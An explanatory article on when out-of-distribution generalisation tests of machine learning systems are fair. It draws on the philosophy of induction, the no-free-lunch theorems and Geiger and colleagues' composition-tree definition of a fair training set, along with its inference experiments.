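# Fair criteria for out-of-distribution generalisation tests of machine learning systems

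## What an out-of-distribution test measures and what a failure can mean

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its developers fit the system to one part of the examples, the training set, and keep back another part, the test set, to see how it handles cases it has not met. The source of the examples produces some kinds of input more often than others, and statisticians call this pattern of frequencies a distribution. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses inputs from a different distribution than the training inputs. Researchers use such tests to find out whether a system has learned a rule that holds beyond its examples or only a regularity particular to those examples.

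The results of an out-of-distribution test are harder to interpret than those of an ordinary test. A system may fail because it learned badly, or because its training examples didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer. A fair test rules out the second possibility.

### Training and test distributions

Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, explains the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests with the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. A test on other UN documents is in-distribution, because the sentences are new but come from the same process. A test on requests from ordinary users is out-of-distribution, because these users write more colloquially and use words with different frequencies.

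For decades, researchers on language systems mostly tested in-distribution, by randomly splitting one collection of data into a training set and a test set. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, report that under this practice, scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later. Researchers then found that systems with record scores on random splits failed on texts of another genre, unfamiliar sentence structures and longer sequences.

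A random split builds in the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so the distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and their correct answers Y is the same in training and in the test. Because P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), this assumption can fail in two ways, which *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) calls covariate shift and concept shift. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), which means that the same input now has a different answer. For example, a translation system trained on data from American users meets concept shift when British users write "football", and it cannot learn the British meaning from the American data. A designer who wants to know whether a system has learned a rule will therefore normally keep the rule fixed and change the inputs.

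How far the inputs move also matters. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the training support as the only inputs for which a learner can ever observe correct answers. A larger collection of UN documents will eventually show how to translate a slang word that appears once in a million sentences, but no quantity of them will help with a word they never contain.

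### Four ways to break the assumption on purpose

Researchers usually build an OOD test by dividing a dataset into training and test examples (a split) so that the two parts differ in some chosen respect. The simplest difference is a new kind of input in the test examples. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions image classifiers that learn from photographs and then have to recognise the same objects in paintings.

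A designer can also change which cues predict the answer. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. The ground then predicts the animal as well as the animal's shape does. In a test picture of a cow on a beach, the shape still predicts a cow, but the ground predicts a camel. A feature that predicts the answer in training but not in the test, such as the ground, is a spurious cue.

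Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a system trained on images of red cars and blue bicycles might be tested on a red bicycle. Length generalisation is the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training. Addition is the usual example. Yang and colleagues note that a model can fit its five-digit training sums perfectly and still fail on six-digit numbers.

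### Two explanations of a failed test

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that, unless the training data were sufficient for the generalisation in question, nobody can be sure whether such a failure comes from a limit of the model or from "a data limitation that no model could overcome". This is a gap in the reasoning of a line of work that takes failure as proof that the model did not learn the task its designers intended. Hupkes and colleagues describe that work in their review of 449 papers on generalisation.

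The available data can fail to settle which rule is correct. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, in the form of a text adventure where the player must work out which weapon defeats which guardian. Each guardian has a class and a role. In one version of the game, the class sets the weapon's size and the role sets its colour, but the player isn't told this and sees only records of earlier fights. Suppose one record shows that a large red weapon beat a ranger who was a prophet, and another shows that a short purple weapon beat a captain who was a chirurgeon (an old word for surgeon). The player now meets a ranger who is a chirurgeon. At least three rules fit both records, and they call for different weapons.

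| Rule that fits both records | Weapon for the ranger who is a chirurgeon |
|---|---|
| Class sets size, role sets colour (the intended rule) | large purple |
| Class sets colour, role sets size | short red |
| Role sets both size and colour | short purple |

The answer is underdetermined because two or more rules fit all the training data but give different answers. A player who brings the short red weapon loses the fight without making a mistake in reasoning. Suppose a third record is added, in which a short red weapon beats a captain who is a prophet. Only the guardian's class and the weapon's size differ from the first record. If class and role act independently, class must determine size and role must determine colour, so the only answer left is large purple. A failure now counts against the player. Zheng and colleagues construct the demonstrations for each of their tasks to meet a condition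 of this sort.

The distinction is not always clear in practice. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) examines networks trained on many small tasks, each with study examples from which to infer a rule. Every rule in training produced between two and eight words. The networks could learn to repeat a word any number of times within that range, but not nine times. This failure alone is ambiguous, because everything the networks had seen was consistent with a limit of eight words. But they also failed outside the range when they only had to copy a sequence from the study examples. A shortage of data is a much weaker explanation for that failure, because the examples contained the answer.

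### A fair test as a relation between three things

A test is fair if the training experience and the stated assumptions together determine the correct answers. Otherwise, it requires unsupported extrapolation. Fairness therefore depends on the training experience, the assumptions and the test questions, and changing any of them can make a fair test unfair.

Experiments by Geiger and colleagues show that a failure can depend on what a model was given in training. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained networks on artificial sentence pairs, with correct answers for both the whole sentences and the phrases inside them. When they withheld the answers for the phrases, every model failed the hardest version of the test. That version was unfair by their own standard, even though they had built the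 sentences in the same way.

It can be difficult to say what a current general-purpose model was trained on. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that developers train these models in several stages, often on undisclosed data. An oddly formatted request for code may resemble data from the first stage but nothing in a later one.

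Distance from the training data is a poor guide to which questions are answerable. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, used a wave pattern whose frequency changes with distance from a centre, and posed queries far from the training points. For a model that had recovered the exact rule, the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of these distant queries. Ensembles of ordinary neural networks were confidently wrong on the same queries, and methods that estimate uncertainty by distance ranked them as the most uncertain. A single score over all the distant points would mix fair questions with unfair ones. Yang and colleagues make the related theoretical point that the number of different inputs training can show matters less than whether they include the ones on which the competing rules disagree.

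Some assumption is always necessary, and Arjovsky calls the problem unsolvable without one. In the game, the assumption was that class and role act independently. Without that assumption, a rule that makes a special exception for rangers who are chirurgeons fits all three records. Another possible assumption is that the true rule depends on only a few features of the input. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves that if the true rule uses at most k of the n available features, and the learner considers only rules of that kind, then what it learns carries over to any test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features used by the true and learned rules, even if the other features change arbitrarily. This guarantee does not cover a learner that hasn't seen cows on beaches and has settled on the colour of the ground, because that feature changes.

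Assumptions can also narrow the possible answers to one that is wrong. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026), a study of data-driven models, gives the example of fitting a straight line to data from a quadratic curve. Exactly one line fits the data best, but it does not follow the curve beyond them. The assumptions must therefore leave a single answer that is also the one the test counts as correct. The designer must also state them openly before seeing the results, because anyone free to add assumptions afterwards could declare almost any test fair.

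### Fairness and difficulty

A fair test can be trivial or very hard. If the training set contains every possible example, the test is fair, and a system can pass it by memory alone. Geiger and colleagues first checked that an explicitly defined learner could reach a perfect score from their training data, and such a reference learner is the core of their proposed formal definition of fairness. They then tried four network designs that were standard at the time, on a test with three equally common answers. The four scored between 47% and 54%, although one of them had reached 98% in training. Two networks with the structure of the problem built into them reached 80% and 90%. Because the training data were sufficient for a perfect score, the low scores are evidence about the networks.

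*HERO'S JOURNEY* is a more recent test that is solvable by design but still hard. People outperformed the strongest model tested by 13% on average on a measure of efficient success, and by 30% on stating the rule in words. The comparison is rough because only seven people took part and stronger models have appeared since.

Conversely, a system can pass an unfair test by luck. A player who has seen only the first two records of the game will bring the right weapon if they happen to expect class to determine size. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one rule over another when both fit the data. A learner passes an unfair test when this bias happens to match the rule the designer intended.

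A system can also pass a fair test by luck. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a visual puzzle in which a grey template determines the shape of the output. OpenAI's model o3 missed the role of the template and proposed deleting the most frequent colour, which worked on the demonstrations only because grey happened to be the most frequent colour in each. Such a rule may still produce the right test answer by coincidence, so a pass doesn't establish that the system found the intended rule.

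### Fairness, validity and social groups

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon the benchmark targets. They reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) similarly criticises AI researchers for mostly reporting benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

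A test can be fair without being valid. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Even if a system's training supplies everything it needs for those questions, its score would be poor evidence of how it handles large numbers.

The reverse case, a valid test used unfairly, arose in Florida in the late 1970s, when the state made a functional literacy exam a condition of the high school diploma. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, barred the state from withholding diplomas on this basis unless it could prove that the exam covered what its schools had taught. Education Week (1982) reported that the court nevertheless found the test valid. The exam may have measured literacy well, but a student's failure might have shown only that the school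 had not taught the material. The court called the match between exam and teaching "curricular validity", but in the vocabulary of OOD testing it is a matter of fairness, because it concerns the relation between the questions and the students' experience.

The plaintiffs in the same lawsuit also argued that the testing programme was racially biased. In the autumn of 1977, 78% of the black students who took the exam failed at least one section, against 25% of the white students. This complaint is about fairness between social groups, whereas the objection to untaught material would stand even if all groups had failed at the same rate. Machine learning researchers also use "fairness" in both senses. Hupkes and colleagues list fairness towards demographic groups as one of four motives for testing generalisation, and cite classifiers that rate harmless sentences as toxic because they contain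 the word "gay". Whether a classifier's training data were sufficient for it to learn better is a separate question.

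## Why every test beyond the training data rests on an assumption

Arjovsky's claim that out-of-distribution generalisation is unsolvable without assumptions follows from a short argument:

1. For any finite set of training examples, many rules fit every example but give different answers to some new input.
2. The examples alone give no reason to prefer one of these rules to another.
3. Anyone who marks one answer to the new input as correct prefers the rules that lead to it.
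4. The marking therefore rests on something besides the examples, namely an assumption about what the true rule is like.

The first premise is easy to check with numbers. Suppose the training examples pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6. The rule 2x fits them, but so does 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) for every number c, because the added term is zero at each training input. At x = 4 the second rule gives 8 + 6c, which can be any number depending on c. More examples don't rule out such alternatives, because each one only adds a factor to the product.

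Bayes' rule makes the second premise precise. For two rules r₁ and r₂ and training data D,

P(r₁ | D) / P(r₂ | D) = [P(D | r₁) / P(D | r₂)] × [P(r₁) / P(r₂)].

If both rules fit every example and the answers contain no random errors, the first factor on the right is 1. The odds between the rules are then the same after the data as before, so anyone who prefers 2x after seeing the three examples already preferred it. (Noisy data can favour one rule slightly, as an example with a sine wave will show.)

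### Hume, grue and quus

David Hume raised this problem in the eighteenth century, when he asked what justifies inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. He held that all such inferences rely on the principle that nature is uniform, and that nobody can justify this principle. Logic can't justify it, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience can't either, because an argument from past uniformity to future uniformity already assumes the principle.

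Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, discuss the philosopher Elliott Sober's objection that although every inference needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. So the designer of the weapons game in *HERO'S JOURNEY* has to defend only the particular assumption that class and role act independently, not the uniformity of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that Sober's point does not defeat the sceptic, because each particular assumption needs its own justification.

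Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that "nature is uniform" is also too vague to pick out a prediction. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so someone who expects the pattern to continue can predict that an emerald first examined after t will be green, or that it will be grue and hence blue. OOD tests usually keep the rule P(Y | X) fixed while the inputs change, but this doesn't settle which prediction is right, because if X includes the date, the "grue" rule is as fixed as the "green" rule.

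Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not make the word artificial, because which definitions contain a date depends on the vocabulary one starts from. He added the word "bleen" for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise".

Saul Kripke posed the puzzle for arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined an operation, "quus", that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If a person has never added a number as large as 57, all their past additions fit both "plus" and "quus", so what makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57, rather than 5? Kripke asked what fact about the person could make it true that they had meant "plus" all along, which is a more radical question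 than how to predict their next answer. Explaining the rule doesn't settle it, because the person has used the words of the explanation in only a limited number of cases too.

A test designer can't refute this sceptic, but doesn't need to, as long as the designer and the people who interpret the results understand the stated assumptions in the same way. Kripke's example does show that the earlier sums alone don't make 5 a mistake. The same is true of any rule that stops applying above a certain size or length.

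### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

In the 1990s David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorems, which extend the problem from single answers to learning methods. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. A learner has to predict whether a bowl is tasty from three yes-or-no features (temperature, colour and smell), so there are 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. Suppose the learner has tried six kinds and none was tasty. Each of the other two may be tasty or not, which leaves four possibilities. The table counts the mistakes that two opposite learners make in each.

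| True answers for the two untried bowls | Mistakes of a learner that predicts "not tasty" for both | Mistakes of a learner that predicts "tasty" for both |
|---|---|---|
| not tasty, not tasty | 0 | 2 |
| not tasty, tasty | 1 | 1 |
| tasty, not tasty | 1 | 1 |
| tasty, tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

On average, both learners are wrong about half of the untried bowls. This holds for any learner, because each untried bowl is tasty in exactly two of the four cases, so any prediction about it is wrong in two. It also holds whatever the first six answers were, and therefore for the average over all 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the eight bowls.

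Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". Cross-validation, for instance, is a standard procedure that picks the algorithm that does best on held-back training examples. On Wolpert's reading, it has no more formal justification than picking the one that does worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies this to two scientists who choose among algorithms in different ways, and finds no a priori basis for preferring either scientist's hypothesis. If nothing more could be said, OOD tests would be pointless, since no failure could show that a system had learned badly.

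Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reply concerns the averaging step. The last row of the table gives all four possibilities equal weight, which isn't a neutral choice. Before the first spoonful, half of the 256 labelings make the eighth bowl tasty. After seven bad bowls, two labelings remain, and one of them makes the eighth bowl tasty, so the odds are still even. Anyone who adopts equal weights has therefore assumed from the start that the bowls already tasted give no information about the next one. Wolpert argued that users of an algorithm must show that the true weights favour it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that equal weights need a justification too, and that Wolpert hasn't given one.

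A weaker result, which doesn't depend on averaging, is that every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. For example, if all the untried bowls are tasty, the first learner in the table fails and the second succeeds. Every such learner therefore has an inductive bias that suits some situations and not others, but it doesn't follow that all biases are equally good. This result is enough for the argument at the start of the section.

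Many standard algorithms take a second input besides the data, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a model. In the simplest case, the model is a list F of candidate rules, and the algorithm picks the one with the fewest training errors. They cite a guarantee that with n examples, the expected error rate of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most √(ln|F| / 2n). With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 examples, that is about 0.02. An algorithm that picks the rule with the most training errors ends up close to the worst rule on the list. So one algorithm can be better than another relative to a model, even though no algorithm is best in every possible world. Similarly, whether a test is fair depends on the stated assumptions.

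This guarantee doesn't extend to OOD tests, because it requires independent examples from a single distribution. If two rules on the list agree on everything the training distribution can produce, the guarantee covers both equally, even when they disagree on every test input. Excluding one of them requires a further assumption. Arjovsky writes that a useful assumption must be weak enough to hold approximately in real problems, yet strong enough to make a practical difference.

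### Simplicity and the C-test

One natural assumption is that the true rule is the simplest one that fits. This favours 2x over the longer formula, and addition over quus, but it requires a measure of simplicity. The best-known measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence on a given computer. Switching to a different computer changes this length by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as a program that translates between the two computers. For a short sequence, this may exceed the difference between two rival rules. Goodman's point about vocabulary applies here too, since "grue" would be the shorter rule on a computer that had it built in.

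Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado dealt with this in 1998 by using one fixed computer. Their C-test (C for comprehension) is an intelligence test in which the test-taker continues letter series generated by short programs in a minimal programming language. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that the test measures an item's difficulty with Kt, a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that, unlike the original, a computer can calculate. Kt is the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time.

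The C-test also applies an early fairness criterion for extrapolation. It admits an item only if the item is "unquestionable", which means that no other program of comparable length fits the letters shown and continues them differently. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives a, b, b, c, c as a series that this rule rejects. If the nth letter appears n times, the next letter is c. If a appears once and every later letter twice, the next letter is d. The two descriptions are about equally long, and it would take a sixth letter to rule one out, so a test-taker who answers d has reasoned no worse than one who answers c.

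The formal version uses a measure of program complexity, under which p\* is the simplest program that generates the series. The item is unquestionable after L terms if every program that reproduces those terms, and is at most δ more complex than p\*, also produces the same next terms. The margin δ is the complexity of the simplest exception clause. Without this limit no item could pass, because "follow p\*, but put a z in the next place" fits the given terms of any series.

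p\* must therefore take at least δ fewer bits than a plain list of the terms, since a list can continue in any way. Suppose each listed term takes 5 bits, the rule takes 40 bits and δ is 10 bits. If we ignore the few fixed bits for a print command, the item needs at least 10 terms, because 5 × 10 = 40 + 10. A more complicated rule takes more bits, so the item must show more terms before it is fair to ask for the next one.

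*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) summarises preliminary experiments in which people's results correlated with the calculated difficulty of the items and with their own IQ scores. This suggests that the minimal language ranks letter series somewhat as people do. It is weaker evidence that people would always rank two rival patterns the same way when they are close in simplicity.

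Hernández-Orallo's 2026 version replaces the minimal language with a language model. A rule's complexity is now the number of bits the model needs to encode its description in English, so rules described in ordinary phrases count as simple. "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" becomes a simple rule for the series Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, whereas the minimal language of the original test contains no knowledge of geography. Of the same 107 valid items, 71 were unquestionable under one model, 76 under another and 80 under a third. These counts depend on a search for rivals by a separate language model, which may have missed some. Even so, whether an item passes the fairness rule can depend on the measure of simplicity.

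### A sine wave and its polynomial double

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, study a case in which two perfectly ordinary rules compete. One is the function sin(x), a wave that repeats every 2π. The other is its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, a standard approximation of the sine near zero:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880.

Between −π and π the two curves are almost identical. Beyond π they separate quickly.

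| x | sin(x) | Degree-9 polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1 | 1.000 |
| π | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2π | 0 | 11.9 |
| 3π | 0 | 796 |

Aguilar and colleagues trained a neural network on the sine function between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. Its error was 0.3% inside the training window and 155.9% outside. They then trained an identical network on the same data, but gave it the pair (sin x, cos x) as input instead of x. The second network's error was 0.3% both inside and outside the window.

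The pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle, and adding 2π to x gives the same point. Every test input between π and 3π therefore lands on a point that the training window already covers, so the network can reuse what it learned in training even though these values of x lie outside the training range.

The new coordinates build in the assumption that the function repeats every 2π. With this assumption the test is fair, because each test answer f(x) equals f(x − 2π), and x − 2π lies in the training window. Without it, passing the test requires extrapolation that the training data don't support. The assumption can also be wrong. When the polynomial is taken as the true rule, the network with circular coordinates has an error of 99.8%. A method that looks for short formulas in powers of x favours polynomials instead. Outside the training window, it made no error when its data came from the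 polynomial, but its error exceeded 9,999% when they came from the sine. Inside the window, its error was 0.0% in both cases.

The two curves differ slightly between −π and π, so the noiseless training data in this experiment were in principle enough to tell them apart. Noise makes this harder. Aguilar and colleagues prove that if each of n measurements has a random error of standard deviation σ, no procedure that uses only data from the window can be right about both candidates with a probability above Φ(√n · ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ε is the typical gap between the curves inside the window, about 0.0016. For σ = 0.1, the limit is 60% with 1,000 measurements, hardly better than a coin toss, and 99% with 100,000. But even unlimited, noiseless data from the window would not be enough to make the test fair, because they cannot exclude a function that equals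 the sine up to π and differs from it after that.

Both curves are smooth and have short formulas, so general assumptions of regularity, the usual response to the no-free-lunch theorems, don't help to choose between them. Data from just outside the window can. In 300 trials with four candidate sets of coordinates, cross-validation inside the window selected the circular ones 244 times, while a comparison on points just beyond the window selected them every time. But those extra points change the learner's experience, so the test is no longer the original one.

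A good choice of coordinates does not always turn extrapolation into interpolation, either. In another experiment, models had to predict the orbital periods of planets far from their stars after training on planets close to their stars. Kepler's third law becomes a straight line after taking logarithms of the distance and the star's mass, but the distant planets still lie beyond the close ones on that line. A linear method with these logarithms had an error of 3.8% on the distant planets. A neural network with the same logarithms had an error of 60.9% because it did not continue the line. The accurate predictions depended on both the choice of coordinates and the assumption, built into the linear model, that the line continues.

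### Inside and outside the data

People often describe OOD failures by saying that a system can interpolate but not extrapolate. For inputs with many features, interpolation usually means handling new inputs that fall inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training inputs. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that new inputs with more than about 100 features almost never fall inside this region.

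An input in the hull must lie between the lowest and highest training values on every feature. With 999 training examples, a new value has a 2 in 1,000 chance of being the lowest or highest of the 1,000. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If they varied independently, the chance that all of them stayed within range would be 0.998³⁰⁷², or about 0.2%. Real pixels are correlated, which raises that chance, but the hull is also much smaller than the box these ranges describe. The eight kinds of oatmeal differ in yes-or-no features, so they are the corners of a cube. No corner lies in the hull of the other seven, so a learner that has tried seven kinds must still extrapolate to the eighth.

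By this definition, nearly every test on images is a test of extrapolation, including the ordinary random splits on which systems do very well. The test images in a random split lie outside the convex hull of the training images, but within the support of the distribution that produced both. A position outside the hull therefore doesn't indicate that a test is unfair, or even hard.

The hull also changes with the coordinates, as the sine wave illustrates, so whether a test counts as extrapolation depends on the representation, which needs to be named. Aguilar and colleagues give an example with microscope images of lymph nodes, which hospitals stain in slightly different colours. They trained a network to detect tumours in images from three hospitals and tested it on a fourth. Its score, the probability that it ranks a tumour image above a normal one, was 0.998 on the training hospitals but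 0.754 on the new one. When they re-rendered all images as if a single laboratory had stained them, the new hospital's colours moved from 3.0 to 0.4 standard deviations away from the training colours, and the score rose to 0.984. A random recolouring of the same mathematical form lowered the score to 0.631.

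## A formal definition of a fair test

A designer who has stated an assumption still has to check that it leaves only one answer to each test question. In 2019 Geiger and colleagues proposed a way to check this for tasks whose answers can be worked out in steps. They specified a very simple learner that makes the required assumption, and called a training set fair if this learner answers every test question correctly after training on that set.

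### Composition trees and the reference learner

To calculate (2 + 3) × 4, one adds 2 and 3, then multiplies the result by 4. The multiplication uses only the 5, so it would make no difference if the 5 had come from 1 + 4. A composition tree describes a task with this structure. Its leaves are the parts of the input. Every other node has a function that takes the values of its children (the nodes directly below it) and produces a new value. The value at the top is the answer.

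Formally, a composition tree consists of an ordered tree T, a set Dom(a) of possible values for each node a, and a function for each node above the leaves. If the children of node a are c₁, …, cₘ, the function is

Func(a): Dom(c₁) × … × Dom(cₘ) → Dom(a).

Together these functions define a function F from whole inputs to answers.

The reference learner receives the shape of the tree and a set of training examples with the correct value written at every node. It keeps a separate lookup table for each node. If a multiplication node turns 5 and 4 into 20 in an example, the learner stores that row. Given a new input, it starts at the leaves and looks up one row after another until it reaches the top. It never guesses a missing row, so it can't multiply 5 by 6 unless a training example included the result.

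A training set is fair with respect to F if the reference learner computes F correctly after learning from it. Geiger and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for fairness: for every node above the leaves, each combination of values its children can have appears at that node in at least one training example. If the learner has the right values for a node's children, this condition ensures that its table contains the row it needs, and the row is correct because it came from a correct example. The learner therefore computes the node's value correctly, and the same reasoning applies at the next node up.

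The training set can be much smaller than the set of possible inputs, because one example fills a row in several tables at once and different inputs lead to the same rows.

### Eight sentences of logic

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with eight sentences of the form "if A then B", written with the arrow ⇒. A is T (true) or F (false). B is also T or F, preceded by either the operator ¬, which swaps T and F, or the operator ε, which leaves the letter unchanged. A sentence is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false. The tree's middle node computes the value of the right side, and its top node combines this value with the letter on the left.

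| Set | Sentence | Value of the right side | Value of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | T ⇒ εF | F | F |
| Training | T ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| Training | F ⇒ ¬T | F | T |
| Training | F ⇒ εT | T | T |
| Test | T ⇒ ¬T | F | F |
| Test | T ⇒ εT | T | T |
| Test | F ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| Test | F ⇒ εF | F | T |

The two letters differ in every training sentence and match in every test sentence, so the test sentences are new in a systematic way. Whether the training sentences determine the values of the test sentences depends on what the learner may assume and what it is shown.

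With no assumptions, each of the four test sentences can be true or false whatever the training sentences were, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible labelings.

Now suppose the learner may assume the tree and that the middle node has two possible values, but is given only the final truth values, not the middle value of each right side. T ⇒ εF is false and T ⇒ ¬F is true. Since the left sides are the same, εF and ¬F must have different middle values, say 0 and 1 respectively. (Swapping the names would not change any final answer.) After T on the left, 0 therefore gives F and 1 gives T. The middle values of ¬T and εT are still unknown, which leaves four cases. In training, ¬T and εT both follow an F on the left and both sentences are true, so their middle values must give T after F.

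| Middle value of ¬T | Middle value of εT | T ⇒ ¬T | T ⇒ εT | F ⇒ ¬F | F ⇒ εF | Labelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | F | T | T | T | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | T | F | T | T | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | F | F | T or F | T | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | T | T | T | T or F | 2 |

In total, six labelings fit. The first row is the intended answer, but the data give no reason to prefer it to the others. The count also depends on the restriction to two middle values. With three, 14 labelings would fit, and with four, all 16 would, because each of the four right sides could then have its own middle value.

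Finally, suppose the training examples also show the truth value of each right side. The middle node's table then has all four rows (εF is F, ¬F is T, ¬T is F, εT is T). The top node's table is also complete, since the four training sentences cover the input pairs T with F, T with T, F with F, and F with T. Only one labeling fits, so the training set is fair.

The intermediate truth values are useless without the tree, because all 16 labelings are possible again if the final answer may depend on the exact words as well as on the value of the right side. Whether the split is fair also depends on the true function. If both operators left the letter unchanged, the top node would never receive T with T or F with F in the same four training sentences, and those are the combinations in the test.

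### The inference experiment

Geiger and colleagues then applied the definition to natural language inference, using pairs of artificial sentences such as "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" and "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". Each sentence has two quantifiers ("every", "not every", "some" or "no") and may contain adjectives, an adverb and a negation. Each noun, verb, adjective or adverb position has 100 possible words, and there are more than 10²⁶ possible sentence pairs.

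The composition tree for this task combines the two sentences from the bottom up. For example, "animal" is a wider term than "dog", so "every animal eats" implies "some dog eats" (assuming that there are dogs). With the quantifiers swapped, the entailment runs the other way, and "every dog eats" implies "some animal eats". Each pair of quantifiers has a table that gives the relation between two phrases for each relation their parts can have. There are seven such relations, including equivalence, entailment in either direction and independence. A fair training set must include every pair of quantifiers with every relation that can occur.

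The hardest version used a minimal set of combinations that still met this condition. The researchers drew 500,000 training examples from this set and 10,000 test examples from the remaining combinations. The networks learned to predict the relation between the whole sentences. They also learned to predict the relations between 11 pairs of matching phrases inside the sentences, because the reference learner also receives the intermediate values.

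They trained six kinds of network five times each. Two of the six use an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a memory as it goes.

| Network | How it handles the two sentences | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | averages the word representations of each sentence, ignoring order | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| LSTM encoder | reads each sentence into one representation | 98.4% | 52.5% |
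| TreeNN | combines the words of each sentence along its own tree | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| Attention LSTM | reads with an LSTM and compares words across the sentences | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| CompTreeNN | combines both sentences along the shared composition tree | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| CompTreeNTN | the same, with a more flexible way of combining | 99.9% | 90.3% |

Guessing would score about 33%. The LSTM encoder shows the clearest failure to generalise, because it had learned the training examples almost perfectly. TreeNN and the attention LSTM hadn't, so their test scores partly reflect difficulty learning the training data. Larger word representations made almost no difference.

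Geiger and colleagues blame the architecture of the four standard networks. Three of them compress each of the two sentences into a single representation before comparing them, whereas the correct procedure compares the sentences phrase by phrase. The fourth, the attention LSTM, can compare individual words but can't repeat the comparison for larger and larger phrases.

The logic example suggests that the phrase labels determine the test answers only for a learner that assumes the tree. The standard networks did not have that assumption built in, and their failure shows that their inductive bias doesn't lead them to combine phrases along the tree. The two task-specific networks had the tree built in and still got 10% to 20% of the answers wrong, whereas a lookup table would have got them all right.

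### A dial between generalisation and memorisation

A fair split can be made easier without changing the task. In a lecture on the project, *Evaluating NLU Models with Harder Generalization Tasks*, Geiger (2019) explains that he first used a random split. Every combination of quantifiers, modifiers and negation appeared in training, so a model could succeed by memorising the combinations. He built the harder split after noticing this.

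The published method has a setting, called the ratio, that moves between these extremes, and the test is fair at every setting. In the eight logic sentences, the right side can be true in two ways, as εT or as ¬F. At ratio 0, the training set pairs each left side with only one of these, T with ¬F and F with εT. The top node still receives every combination of truth values, but half of the sentences are left for the test. At ratio 1, the training set may include every way of producing each value with every left side, so it contains all eight sentences and a learner can memorise them.

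As Geiger and colleagues raised the ratio in the inference task, the two task-specific networks quickly reached perfect scores. The four standard ones improved substantially only near the memorisation end, and CBoW never solved the task because it can't distinguish sentences that contain the same words in a different order. A single score on a fair test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the test also appears in the training data.

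All six networks failed the unfair test, which had no phrase labels. Of the four standard networks, only CBoW did significantly better on the fair test, which included the labels. The other three scored about the same on both. At the easiest setting, however, the task-specific networks were perfect even without phrase labels, because the full sentences contained so much redundant information.

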